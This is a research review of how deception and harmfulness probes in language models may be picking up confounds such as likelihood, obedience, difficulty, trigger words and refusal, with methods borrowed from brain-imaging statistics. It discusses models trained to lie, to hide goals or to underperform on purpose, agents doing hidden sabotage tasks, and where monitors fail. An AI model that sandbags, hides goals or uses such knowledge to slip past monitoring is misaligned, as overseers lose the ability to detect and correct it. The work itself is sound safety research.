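The measure is high when a few directions can't summarise the activations. In GPT-2 small, it averaged 0.165 for the deceiver, 0.077 for the naive liar and 0.076 for honest answers. In GPT-2 medium, the figures were 0.178, 0.078 and 0.082. Nyoma concludes that the measure reflects a conflict with the model's knowledge, because being wrong alone made almost no difference.

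The control equalises the answers but not the prompts, because only the deceiver's prompt contains the trigger word. Residual rank rises with prompt length, as Nyoma acknowledges. A ten-token prompt has only two singular values beyond the first eight, so one more token adds a third. Nyoma ran a length-matched test, but it used role-played lies in Qwen2.5-1.5B and had no naive liar. Matching the lengths lowered the ratio of lies' scores to honest answers' scores from 1.49 to 1.33, and every lie still scored higher. But the padding was one repeated word, which probably adds less variety to the activations than a role-play instruction of the same length.

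Uncertainty also raises the measure. In Phi-3-mini, honest answers averaged 0.117, genuine errors 0.198 and lies 0.300. In the smallest Qwen model, errors also scored above honest answers, and Nyoma accepts that residual rank there partly reflects how hard the question is. The naive-liar comparison was run only on two versions of GPT-2, which are tiny by current standards. It is worth repeating on a modern model, with a harmless extra word in the naive liar's prompt.

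Another way to hold the text constant is to compare denials of knowledge. Liars' Bench, a collection of lies by four open models, includes cases in which a model claims not to know the answer to a hazardous question after showing elsewhere that it does. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) found 78 lies and 112 honest replies from Llama-3.3-70B that all consist of the sentence "I do not know the answer." It tested how well directions computed from honest and deceptive role-play ranked lies above honest replies. Adding roles that deny knowledge had improved the ranking on the full set of these questions. When the replies were identical, the three main role-play directions did no better than random ones on Llama and Qwen and were borderline on Gemma, while one of them did better than random on Mistral. This suggests that on the full set, the directions had mostly responded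 to the wording of a denial.

They had more success with a direction for knowledge. They took questions that the model could answer and questions that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and put the same denial after each. The direction separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the four models, did so narrowly on a third, and did not on the fourth.

In a sense, this direction is a difficulty probe, but difficulty is part of what makes "I do not know" a lie, because the sentence is false only if the model knows the answer. If researchers matched the questions on whether the model could answer them, they could no longer compare lies with honest denials. The direction alone can't identify lies, since the model also knows the answer when it answers honestly. The lies and honest denials also respond to different questions, so topic could account for some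 of the separation.

### Lies checked against what the model believes

All these tests assume that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of open models that other researchers had trained to lie, and found little evidence of such beliefs in most of them. A model trained to call the sky green may have come to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically. In either case the model isn't lying, so a deception probe that scores at chance on it may be working correctly.

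Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models of their own, with seven kinds of secret. One kind of model believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly at mathematics in English. The models write out their reasoning before answering, and the researchers kept only lies for which the reasoning showed the model's belief. They also checked that the secret influenced behaviour outside the training data, using new questions that depend on the user's gender without asking about it, such as a request to translate a sentence into a language whose grammar marks the speaker's gender. On these questions, the gender-secret models built on the newer of two base models assumed the expected gender 78% of the time.

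The detectors did much worse on these models than on lies that models were prompted to tell. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies not flagged, so 0.5 is chance. The last detector classifies the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions that follow the reply.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
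|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The instruction-pair probe looks useless by balanced accuracy but moderately good by AUROC. It still tends to rank lies above honest replies, but the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary conversations, doesn't separate the two well. To test whether training or the subject of the lie caused the probes' poor results, they also gave ordinary models the gender secret in a prompt. The instruction-pair probe was still near chance, so it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 with the prompt, which suggests that training caused its decline.

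A judge model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen the lies by reading the same reasoning. The results on prompted lies were more encouraging. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, every detector tended to work better on the more capable ones.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) got far better results, partly on the same models. Their training set has 163,016 conversations and guards against several of the confounds above. Many contain a true or false answer, then a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", then "Yes" or "No", in all four combinations, so "Yes" is a lie as often as it is the truth. The set also balances the labels and controls for length. They trained ensembles of linear probes, as well as larger probes that combine many tokens and layers, including a small transformer they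 call the axial probe.

One of their tests comes close to controlling for task performance. They asked a model a multiple-choice question ten times with no pressure and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. Then they added a hint, such as an answer key, that pointed to a different answer, and sampled until they had one reply that followed the hint and one that did not. They then asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. Both replies come from the same question and prompt, so the probe can't separate them by difficulty, and the ten answers are good evidence of what the model believed beforehand. In Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, the axial probe was nearly perfect.

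So was a baseline with no probe, which Hollinsworth and colleagues call the self-report logit. It compares the probabilities the model gives to the admission and the denial when asked the final question. The axial probe was better than this baseline on the smallest Qwen model and two of the Nemotron models. Both methods could also succeed by detecting whether a reply follows the hint, which is easier than comparing an answer with a belief. Every dishonest reply in this test follows the hint, and no honest reply does.

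Two designs tested probes on models with hidden goals. In the first, two models deny having the same goal in the same words, but only one of them is lying. The axial probe scored 0.995, though the models also differ in training, so the probe might have detected which model produced the denial rather than whether it was a lie. In the second, a single model denies its own goal and also denies goals it doesn't have, so the model stays the same but the goal under discussion changes. Scores ranged from 0.904 to 0.997 for five of eight models. Neither of these differences occurs in both designs, so success in both is better evidence that the probe detects deception than a higher score in either one would be.

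The self-report logit had a median AUROC of 0.913 over the eight models, and the axial probe had 0.908. The probe may well detect what the model believes about its own honesty, but on these lies it adds little to the information in the output probabilities. The conclusion is similar for correctness probes when they are compared with model confidence.

The probe's main failure was on the model that underperforms in mathematics, where it scored 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has this goal when asked about it, and they raised the score to 0.93 by including an example of the behaviour in the conversation. Yet Cooney and colleagues considered this secret the best established of all, because the models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new mathematics questions. Both could be right if the model has the belief while doing mathematics but not in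 conversation. But this explanation is risky to rely on, because if every miss counts as a missing belief, the probe can't fail. The added example also puts evidence of the secret into the text, so the probe could be responding to that evidence rather than to the model's belief.

The same probes worked as monitors of software agents. In SHADE-Arena, where some agents are instructed to carry out a hidden task alongside their real one, the best probe scored 0.987, and the best text monitor that couldn't see the agents' reasoning scored 0.977. The honest examples include steps that a sabotaging agent took before it began the hidden task, so the instruction alone can't explain the probe's score. But a monitor that reads only the actions does nearly as well, so the result is evidence that probes are useful and take little compute, not that they detect belief.

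### Which failures are performance confounds?

The first condition for a valid comparison is that performance and deception can vary separately. This is easy to meet here, because a capable model can lie fluently about an easy question. The studies differ on the other two conditions, which are whether performance variables separate the two groups and whether the labels come from performance.

| Comparison | Performance variables | Source of the label | What else differs |
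|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction pairs (Natarajan and colleagues) | Likelihood of the reply unmatched | The instruction | Persona, vocabulary, obedience |
| Shared persona prompt (von Klinski and colleagues) | Likelihood reversed | Facts the model states by default | Obedience to the persona |
| Secret bit (Jayabahu) | Accuracy equal; likelihood follows the prescribed answer | The bit in the prompt | The prescribed answer |
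| Naive liar (Nyoma) | Accuracy equal; confidence unmatched | How each model was trained | Trigger word, length |
| Identical denials (Al Zami and colleagues) | Difficulty differs by design | The model's other answers | Topic of the question |
| Hinted answers (Hollinsworth and colleagues) | Difficulty equal; likelihood unmatched | Ten neutral answers | Following the hint |
| Trained secrets (Cooney and colleagues) | Unmatched | Written reasoning | Topic of the question |

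Most of the clear failures would remain even if performance were perfectly matched, because the confounds are obedience, role-play and training history rather than difficulty, confidence or likelihood. The truth probe that scores 0.070 on compliance has already passed the test for likelihood. Both probes flag the recited line about a grandmother, although it is easy, predictable and harmless. The Did-You-Lie probe does worse because of how the model acquired its secret.

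Likelihood probably contributes to the instruction-pair probe's failures, since the probe scores 0.399 when false answers are the likely ones, and uncertainty contributes to Nyoma's measure in small models. In Jayabahu's game and under the shared persona prompt, likelihood and obedience change together, so neither experiment can separate their effects. Separating them would require a lie that is obedient but unlikely, or disobedient but likely.

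When a probe is used as a monitor, this distinction may matter less than the direction of the probe's errors. A model that learned to lie because lying was rewarded is doing what it was trained to do when it lies, and its lies are fluent, probable text. A probe that scores disobedient or unlikely replies as deceptive will tend to rank those lies as honest.

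## What do harmfulness probes respond to besides harm?

A harmfulness probe predicts whether a request asks for help in doing harm. The harmful and harmless examples usually come from separate collections, which differ in topic, phrasing and length as well as in harm. The harmful requests also contain more alarming words, and a chat model is more likely to refuse them. The harmless requests are probably more familiar to the model, because they resemble the requests developers use to train chat models.

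*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) trained probes on 300 harmful requests from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from Alpaca. The paper acknowledges that the probes may have separated the two sets by source, topic or phrasing. Vocabulary alone can be enough to tell harmful text from harmless text. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a classifier given only words and word pairs detected toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) with AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98.

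Using the same harmless examples for every probe can also make different kinds of harm look alike. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, from racial hate to employment scams, using 10 harmful requests per kind and 10 Alpaca prompts as the harmless baseline. In almost every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the variance among the 55 probes. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness has a simple structure. But if each probe's direction is roughly

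$$\theta_k \approx \mu_k - \mu_{\text{Alpaca}},$$

then all 55 contain the same term, $-\mu_{\text{Alpaca}}$, and would point in similar directions even if the kinds of harm had little in common. The words that the probes scored highest fit this explanation. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, shared nine of their ten words, including "Halifax", "spokesman" and "the".

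### Phrasing and trigger words

Wang and colleagues tested whether harmfulness probes rely on phrasing and vocabulary. They trained probes for seven models on harmless requests from Alpaca and harmful requests from one of two collections. The probes classified held-out requests from the same sources almost perfectly. On new collections, they correctly classified 79% to 95% of the harmless requests in Dolly, but at most 31% of the harmful ones in HarmBench and 43% of those in AdvBench. They classified most requests from the new collections as harmless, including the harmful ones.

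For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only how often words and short phrases occur in each class. Its accuracy on data from the training sources was 84% to 100%, and usually above 95%. The words were therefore enough to separate the collections, but the probes may not have relied on them. Probes that read the first layer, where the model has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate.

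A further test kept the structure of each harmful request but removed the harm. GPT-4o replaced the dangerous words, for example "bomb" with "bread", and then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table gives the percentage of requests classified correctly. For the rewritten and paraphrased requests, the correct answer is "harmless".

| Harmful training data | Test | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-14B |
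|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | Same sources | 99.6 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| BeaverTailsEval | HarmBench, harmful | 29.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| AdvBench | Same sources | 99.0 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| AdvBench | AdvBench, rewritten as harmless | 24.4 | 20.6 | 26.4 |
| AdvBench | Harmless rewrites, paraphrased | 82.7 | 96.0 | 99.8 |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the harmless rewrites of AdvBench as harmful. Across all the collections tested this way, they flagged between 63% and 92%. A probe that detected only harm would not flag these requests, so the structure of the requests must have contributed a lot to the results.

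The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence. The paraphrases are less like the training data than the rewrites are, and similar probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless. Wang and colleagues could have tested whether the probes were responding to the change in phrasing or defaulting to "harmless" by paraphrasing the harmful originals, but they paraphrased only the harmless versions. The rewriting may also have made the text less probable. "How to make a bread" is slightly ungrammatical, and the instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder [sic] clothes". A probe that responded to improbable text might flag such requests for that reason, and Wang and colleagues did not measure log-probability.

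One test of whether the probes respond to trigger words used the harmless half of XSTest, which contains questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions as harmful.

The models classified ordinary requests much better than the probes did. When Wang and colleagues asked three models directly whether requests were harmful, the models were right on at least 96.5% of every collection, including HarmBench. The researchers infer that the models understand harmfulness and the probes fail to use that understanding. However, the reported results don't include the rewritten requests or XSTest, so the models' answers might also depend partly on alarming words.

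### Training with alarming words on both sides

Trigger words were a reliable sign of harm in the training data of Wang and colleagues' probes, so training did little to stop the probes from relying on them. XSTest also contains harmful questions with the same vocabulary, such as how to kill a person. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes on both the safe and harmful questions and tested each probe on types of question left out of its training. The AUROC was between 0.878 and 0.931 for four models, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text. The probes therefore used something that simple statistics of words and letters don't capture.

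The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, a different benchmark that includes both harmful requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. The probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840, and the text classifier scored 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful requests, 29% to 42% of the alarming but harmless ones, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm.

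These were base models, which had not yet been trained to refuse as chat models are. It is therefore less likely that the probes succeeded by detecting an upcoming refusal, although Tsatsos notes that other researchers have found traces of refusal in base models too.

Harm probes score higher when the harmful and harmless requests are more closely matched. Bosco and Srinivasan (2026), in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, combined hand-written templates with harmful and harmless actions of the same length. A probe given only surface features scored 0.54 on these requests, while harm probes on the best components of the model Falcon-Mamba scored 0.95 and 0.99. The score was 0.78 when the training data excluded the hardest category of XSTest. The two requests in a pair still name different actions, so they can differ in topic, likelihood and whether the model refuses.

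Probes can distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones even without obvious trigger words. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) paired a harmful and a harmless request with each of 198 photographs, then replaced the photographs with a grey image. On the 133 pairs that contained none of 80 hazard words, probes on two models scored 0.976 and 0.973. The paper attributes these scores to differences in phrasing and in what the requests refer to. But the text also expresses the harmful intent, so a probe that detected harm could score just as well.

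### Matched statements and their negations

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) uses statements rather than requests, and pairs each harmful statement with a safe one. One pair contrasts "Women are too emotional to lead" with "Women are effective leaders in many fields". The main datasets contain 622 pairs that mix rephrasing with negation and 625 pairs built by negation. In the negation set, "not" appears in 52.8% of the harmful statements and 47.5% of the safe ones, so detecting "not" does little to tell them apart.

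Sadiekh and colleagues add "Yes" and "No" to each statement and train a CCS probe, which needs no labels. For each pair this gives four probabilities: $p(s^+)$ and $p(s^-)$ for the safe statement with "Yes" and "No", and $p(h^+)$ and $p(h^-)$ for the harmful one. Besides the accuracy with which these separate safe from harmful statements, they use two measures of consistency. Polar consistency compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

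$$PC = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(p(s^+) - p(h^-))^2 + (p(s^-) - p(h^+))^2\right].$$

It is negative if the "Yes" and "No" versions disagree about which statement the probe favours. The contradiction index is high when the probe accepts or rejects both statements:

$$CI = p(s^+)\,p(h^+) + p(s^-)\,p(h^-).$$

A probe that gives 0.92 and 0.08 for the safe statement and 0.11 and 0.89 for the harmful one has a polar consistency of 0.001 and a contradiction index of 0.17. Values close to zero are best, but a probe that always outputs 0.5 also has a polar consistency of zero, and its contradiction index is 0.5. Neither measure is therefore meaningful without the probe's accuracy.

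Accuracy reached 0.75 in 28% of layers in the seven models with at least 2 billion parameters, which were versions of Llama and Gemma, but in only 1.6% of layers in the nine smaller models, which included GPT-2 and DeBERTa. Models with instruction tuning or training on related tasks generally did better than those without it. The paper's extended version (2025) reports accuracy above 0.8 for the instruction-tuned Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. Among the larger models, the median contradiction index in layers with an accuracy of at least 0.75 was 0.410, which corresponds to symmetric outputs of about 0.71 and 0.29. An uninformative probe would score 0.5, so the separation is real but modest.

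As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322, compared with changes of 0.030 and 0.073 between rephrased and negated pairs. They take this as evidence that the probe detects meaning, but the control changes likelihood as well as meaning, because "Women are ttt suited for leadership roles" is very improbable text. Replacing "not" with an ordinary word such as "still" would change the meaning with less effect on fluency.

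Some pairs also differ by more than a negation. For example, the extended version pairs "Women are not suited for leadership roles" with "Women excel in leadership roles".

A larger difficulty is that the safe statement is usually also true, or one a chat model would endorse. CCS looks for a direction that consistently separates the "Yes" and "No" versions, so the probe could separate these pairs by detecting truth or agreement rather than harm. Testing it on harmful truths and harmless falsehoods would distinguish these possibilities, but the datasets pair harmful claims with acceptable ones.

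### Harm or refusal?

Researchers have used nearly the same subtraction to find a direction for harmfulness and a direction for refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) subtracts the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones and interprets the result as a refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* also uses the term "refusal direction" for the difference between activations on AdvBench and Alpaca, two datasets that other researchers use to train harm probes. *Prefix Probing* (2025) computes a "harmfulness score" by comparing the probabilities that the model begins its answer by refusing and by agreeing.

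Refusal is a poor proxy for harm because trigger words can also cause it. In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) added one unrelated harm word to the end of each of 130 requests that eight models had answered. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) found that a safety-trained model refused 98.67% of 150 harmful requests and 94.67% of harmless counterparts with the same sensitive vocabulary. A probe that detected only a coming refusal could therefore flag the question about killing a Python process. The false alarms that Wang and colleagues reported on XSTest don't show whether the probe responded to the word itself or to the refusal it might cause.

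Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most direct attempt to separate harmfulness from refusal, in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. They compared harmful and harmless requests, dividing each set by whether the model refused or answered. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that end the user's turn.

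At the end of the request, the activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for answered harmless ones. The activations for harmless requests that the model refused were closer to those for other harmless requests. At the end of the prompt, activations grouped by whether the model refused. Activations at the end of the request therefore contain something that correlates with harm and isn't simply the coming refusal. If alarming words caused the model to refuse harmless requests, the result for those requests is also some evidence against trigger words as the explanation.

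Zhao and colleagues also found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2. This is weaker evidence, because the directions come from different tokens, whose activations can differ for many reasons. In another test, they asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests from "No" to "Certainly", whereas pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Because "Certainly" sounds like agreement, a tendency to refuse would not produce that answer.

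Other studies have found similar results. *SafeDepth* (2026) detected harmful intent at a middle layer, although later processing could still change whether the model refused. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) found partly distinct directions for harmfulness and refusal.

A direction that is separate from refusal may still not represent harm. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction at the end of the request and found that the identity of the last token explained the scores in 71 of 75 runs. For example, if only one set of requests uses full stops, a probe at this position can separate harmful from harmless requests by punctuation. Zhao and colleagues' four groups don't rule this out unless the endings are balanced across them.

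### Has anyone matched likelihood, confidence or difficulty?

Nobody seems to have published a test of a harmfulness probe on harmful and harmless requests matched for log-probability or difficulty, or a comparison of the model's confidence on the two sets. *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content* (2025) measures the perplexity of safe and unsafe answers, but to test whether changing a model's activations makes unsafe answers less likely, not as a control for a probe. The successes and failures above therefore don't show how much harmfulness probes depend on task performance.

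A suitable test would change one word of a request. "How do I poison the rats in my garden?" is an ordinary question about pest control, while the same question about cats is harmful. Both contain "poison", have the same structure and need similar knowledge to answer. The question about rats is probably more likely as text, but replacing "rats" with "voles" might make the harmless question less likely than the one about cats. If the changed words have the same number of tokens, everything before them cancels, and the difference in log-probability is

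$$\Delta = \sum_{i \ge k}\left[\log P(h_i \mid h_{<i}) - \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i})\right],$$

where $h$ is the harmful request, $s$ the harmless one and $k$ the position of the first token that differs. Researchers could select pairs so that $\Delta$ is positive about as often as negative and averages zero, then check that log-probability alone has an AUROC near 0.5.

They would also need to balance the words, or a probe could learn to associate an unrelated word such as "cats" with harm. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) offers a method for this. It paired harmful requests with harmless counterparts while keeping a running count of words that appeared on only one side. The median pair differs by seven words, but 15% of pairs differ by three or fewer, and these would be a good place to look for candidates. In a check, 5.26% of the pairs had disputed labels, so people should also judge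 the selected requests.

Refusal is harder to match, because a chat model will probably answer the question about rats and refuse the one about cats. Researchers could measure refusal with the score from *Prefix Probing* and keep only pairs with nearly equal scores. The set should include pairs the model refuses as well as pairs it answers, so that its harmful requests aren't only ones the model failed to recognise. The model should also be about equally confident in its opening words for both requests in a pair. Repeating the test on the base model would help show whether the result depends on refusal training.

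Researchers could then test existing probes on this set. They could also train a new probe on some of the pairs and test it on pairs with different words.

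## Which controls remove a confound, and which only appear to?

Building matched examples by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers often try to remove a confound statistically instead. Neuroscientists have tried most of the available methods in brain decoding, where they train a classifier to predict what a person is seeing or doing from a brain scan.

Todd, Nystrom and Cohen (2013), in *Confounds in multivariate pattern analysis*, tried to decode from brain activity which rule a person was following when they responded to a stimulus. A classifier seemed to detect the rules in the prefrontal cortex, although average activity there did not differ between them. But each person responded faster under some rules than others, and when Todd and colleagues controlled for reaction time, the classifier could no longer distinguish the rules. It may have detected how hard each person found a rule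 rather than the rule itself.

### Confounds that cancel in an average

The science blogger Neuroskeptic, in *fMRI*, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical experiment in which people picture apples or bananas. People who had an apple for breakfast might find apples easier to picture, while others find bananas easier. Suppose a brain area's activity is one standard deviation higher on whichever task the person finds harder. If half the people find apples harder and half find bananas harder, the average difference between the tasks is zero. But a decoder trained separately on each person learns the direction of that person's difference, and it is right on about 69% of trials for everyone. Opposite differences do not cancel when researchers average accuracy across people, because each decoder scores above chance whichever task is harder.

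Likelihood is of little use to a single probe trained on both the plain and the negated statements about cities from Marks and Tegmark. But separate probes trained on each set can both use it, which would make their average score high. Researchers therefore need to check for a likelihood gap within every set on which they train a probe, not only in the pooled data.

Woolgar, Golland and Bode (2014), in *Coping with confounds in multivoxel pattern analysis*, compared two ways of removing the effect of reaction time in their own data, and found that reaction time had a negligible effect on rule decoding. A confound that accounts for all the decoding in one dataset can therefore have little effect in another. They agree that decoders are more exposed to confounds than averages are, but accept this in exchange for greater sensitivity and see no reason to go back to averages. Todd and colleagues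 also objected only to the claim that a brain area represents a rule. They have no objection to the claim that its activity predicts one, and prediction is often all that a company needs from a monitoring probe.

### Matching and deleting

Matching by design equalises the confound before anyone trains a probe. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) sets a demanding standard for probes meant to detect whether a model saw a benchmark's questions during training, by comparing them with questions it had not seen. The two sets should be so alike that someone who reads only the text can't tell better than chance which set a question came from. Randomly splitting one pool of questions before training the model meets this standard exactly.

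For a harmfulness or truth probe, researchers can't change the label while keeping the text the same, because the text determines the label. For example, the wording of a request shows whether it asks for help with a crime. Researchers can match the texts on other variables, but only on those they have thought of and measured, so matching can't rule out an unmeasured confound.

Testing a probe on data where the confound is reversed doesn't require the two sides to be equal, but it too covers only the confounds researchers think to reverse. The truth probe that von Klinski and colleagues tested passed when likelihood was reversed but failed when obedience was reversed.

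A quicker way to match is to delete examples from an existing dataset until the confound no longer predicts the label. In *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018) tried this on brain scans of 217 people, aiming to predict gender without relying on brain size, which correlated with gender at about .6. They deleted scans until the correlation was no longer significant, which left 117 or 131 people, depending on the type of scan. In many of their analyses the classifier then performed better, although losing nearly half of its data and one of its best predictors should have made it worse.

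Simulations by Snoek and colleagues show that balancing a dataset by deleting examples tends to remove the ones that are hardest to classify. Suppose an activation rises with truth and falls with likelihood. The two effects cancel for true statements that are very likely and for false statements that are very unlikely, so both are hard to classify. When true statements are more likely on average, these are the statements a researcher has to delete to balance the data. In the simulated dataset with the largest effect, deletion raised accuracy from 58.9% to 80.1%. The classifier got 75% of the deleted examples wrong but only 20% of the ones kept.

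Snoek and colleagues conclude that deletion biases accuracy upwards, and suggest that matching before data collection can do the same. This bias is a problem when estimating how a classifier will perform on ordinary data. It is less of a problem when testing whether activations contain any information about truth apart from likelihood, because deletion left accuracy at chance when the simulated data contained almost no signal.

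Deleting examples also makes a failure hard to interpret. Rane, de Man and colleagues (2022), in *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse*, deleted examples to balance sex and recruitment site, and their classifier's result was no longer significant. They attributed this to the loss of 100 to 250 training examples. When they instead balanced the groups by repeating examples from the smaller ones, the result was significant again.

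A better check is to delete the same number of examples without matching and compare the results with those from the matched set. *Neural Congruency Effects in the Multi-Source Interference Task Vanish in Healthy Youth* compared brain activity on trials with and without conflicting information. The difference in a frontal area was significantly smaller when trials were matched on reaction time than in an unmatched subsample. Reaction time therefore explained at least part of the difference, though a small effect may remain after matching.

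### Keeping only what the model gets right

Many studies keep only the facts that a model answers correctly, so that ignorance can't explain a probe's score. *BOLD Correlates of Trial-by-Trial Reaction Time Variability in Gray and White Matter* notes that many brain researchers also analyse only correct trials, but it cites a survey in which only 9% of 170 studies had modelled reaction time. Accuracy is equal after this filter only because the researcher has removed the errors, as in comparisons of aware and unaware perception.

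The filter may change little, as a worked example shows. Suppose the model answers 90% of easy questions correctly and guesses on hard ones, getting half of them right. Suppose also that 80% of the true statements in a dataset are easy, compared with 40% of the false ones.

| Statements kept | Easy, among true | Easy, among false | AUROC of difficulty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 40% | 0.70 |
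| Correct on one attempt | 88% | 55% | 0.67 |
| Correct on five attempts out of five | 99% | 93% | 0.53 |

Filtering on a single correct answer barely reduces what a probe could gain from differences in difficulty. Requiring five correct answers works much better, because a model rarely guesses correctly five times in a row. But this only matches questions on success rate. A model can answer two questions correctly every time while giving one answer a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.8, and it may recall one fact directly and work out the other. A probe can use these differences, so researchers still have to compare confidence and likelihood after filtering.

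### Regressing the confound out

Regression keeps all the data and changes the activations instead. For each coordinate $x_j$ of the activation, researchers estimate how much it changes with the confound $c$, then subtract that part:

$$x_j^{\text{corrected}} = x_j - (\hat{a}_j + \hat{\beta}_j c).$$

Snoek and colleagues found that the result depends on which data they used to estimate $\hat{a}_j$ and $\hat{\beta}_j$. When they estimated them on the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test sets, the classifier did worse than chance on some of the brain scans and on simulated data with no signal. With 1,000 features and a confound that matched the label perfectly, it got every test example wrong.

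The below-chance score comes from the correction, not from a reversed confound. Features unrelated to a label still correlate with it slightly by accident. If the confound resembles the label, removing it from the whole dataset also removes most of these accidental correlations, leaving them closer to zero than chance would. If a feature still correlates with the label at +0.1 in the training part, it will tend to correlate negatively in the test part, because the two correlations must nearly cancel. A classifier that learns the positive correlation will then tend to predict the wrong label in the test part.

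The solution is to estimate the coefficients from the training part alone and apply them to both parts, repeating this for every split. On data with no signal, this kept accuracy at chance. On the brain scans, performance fell from as much as 0.85 to about 0.70. Chance is 0.5, and predictions from brain size alone scored about 0.8. Snoek and colleagues recommend only this version.

They also suggest that Todd and colleagues may have become unable to decode the rules because they applied regression to the whole dataset. Woolgar and colleagues instead accounted for reaction time while estimating the brain's response to each event, and could still decode the rules. This difference in method is a plausible but unproven explanation, since the two groups also analysed different data.

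### When the confound and the target go together

Even when done correctly, regressing out a confound that correlates strongly with the target also removes much of the target. Weber, Teplin and colleagues (2022), in *Confounds in neuroimaging*, used several types of brain scan to predict grip strength. The scans explained 11% to 54% of the variance in strength, but at most 7.5% after correction for sex. They also predicted sex with 68% to 93% accuracy, which fell to 57% to 69% after correction for strength. Each variable looks like a confound when the other is the target, and regression can't show which one the scans reflect.

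The loss is easy to calculate for a truth probe. Suppose a coordinate of the activation tracks only truth, averaging 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, with noise of standard deviation 1. Its AUROC is then 0.92. If truth correlates with log-probability at $r$, regressing out log-probability shrinks the gap between true and false statements to $1 - r^2$ of its original size. It also adds some noise, because log-probability varies among statements with the same label. The values of $|r|$ below come from three of Marks and Tegmark's datasets.

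| Correlation with log-probability | Share of the truth gap left | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| .63 (negative in the data) | 60% | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| .85 | 28% | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| .95 | 10% | 0.92 | 0.55 |

Regression would make this probe appear to rely almost entirely on likelihood for the Spanish vocabulary statements, where the correlation is .95, even though the probe never used likelihood. A large drop after regression is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects the confound. If the signal survives, that is better evidence that the probe detects something else, as long as researchers measured the confound well and removed it fully.

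Linear concept erasure aims to remove everything a linear probe could use. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear classifier can predict a category from the activations if and only if every category has the same mean activation. Their method makes the means equal while changing the activations as little as possible. The edit uses only the activation, so researchers can apply it to new text without measuring the confound there.

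Erasure has the same problem with correlated variables. If true statements are more likely, equalising the activations of likely and unlikely statements also brings those of true and false statements closer together. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege et al., 2025) addresses this with a method that also preserves the covariance between the activations and a chosen target. This is useful for building a classifier, but not for testing whether a truth signal is independent of likelihood, because with truth as the target, the method would preserve all of the activations' covariance with the truth labels, including any part due to likelihood.

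Projecting out a single direction often removes less of the confound than erasure does. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), a probe separated plausible from specious claims about research methods. The specious claims were shorter, and length alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.81. To control for length, the study trained a regression to predict it from the activations and projected out the regression's direction. The probe's AUROC on new subject areas fell from 0.92 to 0.79, and the study infers that the probe detects more than length. But the direction that best predicts length is usually not the direction in which activations shift with length, so some information about length may remain. *Refit the Probe* (2026) recommends training a new probe on the edited activations before interpreting the result. Here that would mean checking that a new probe can't predict length.

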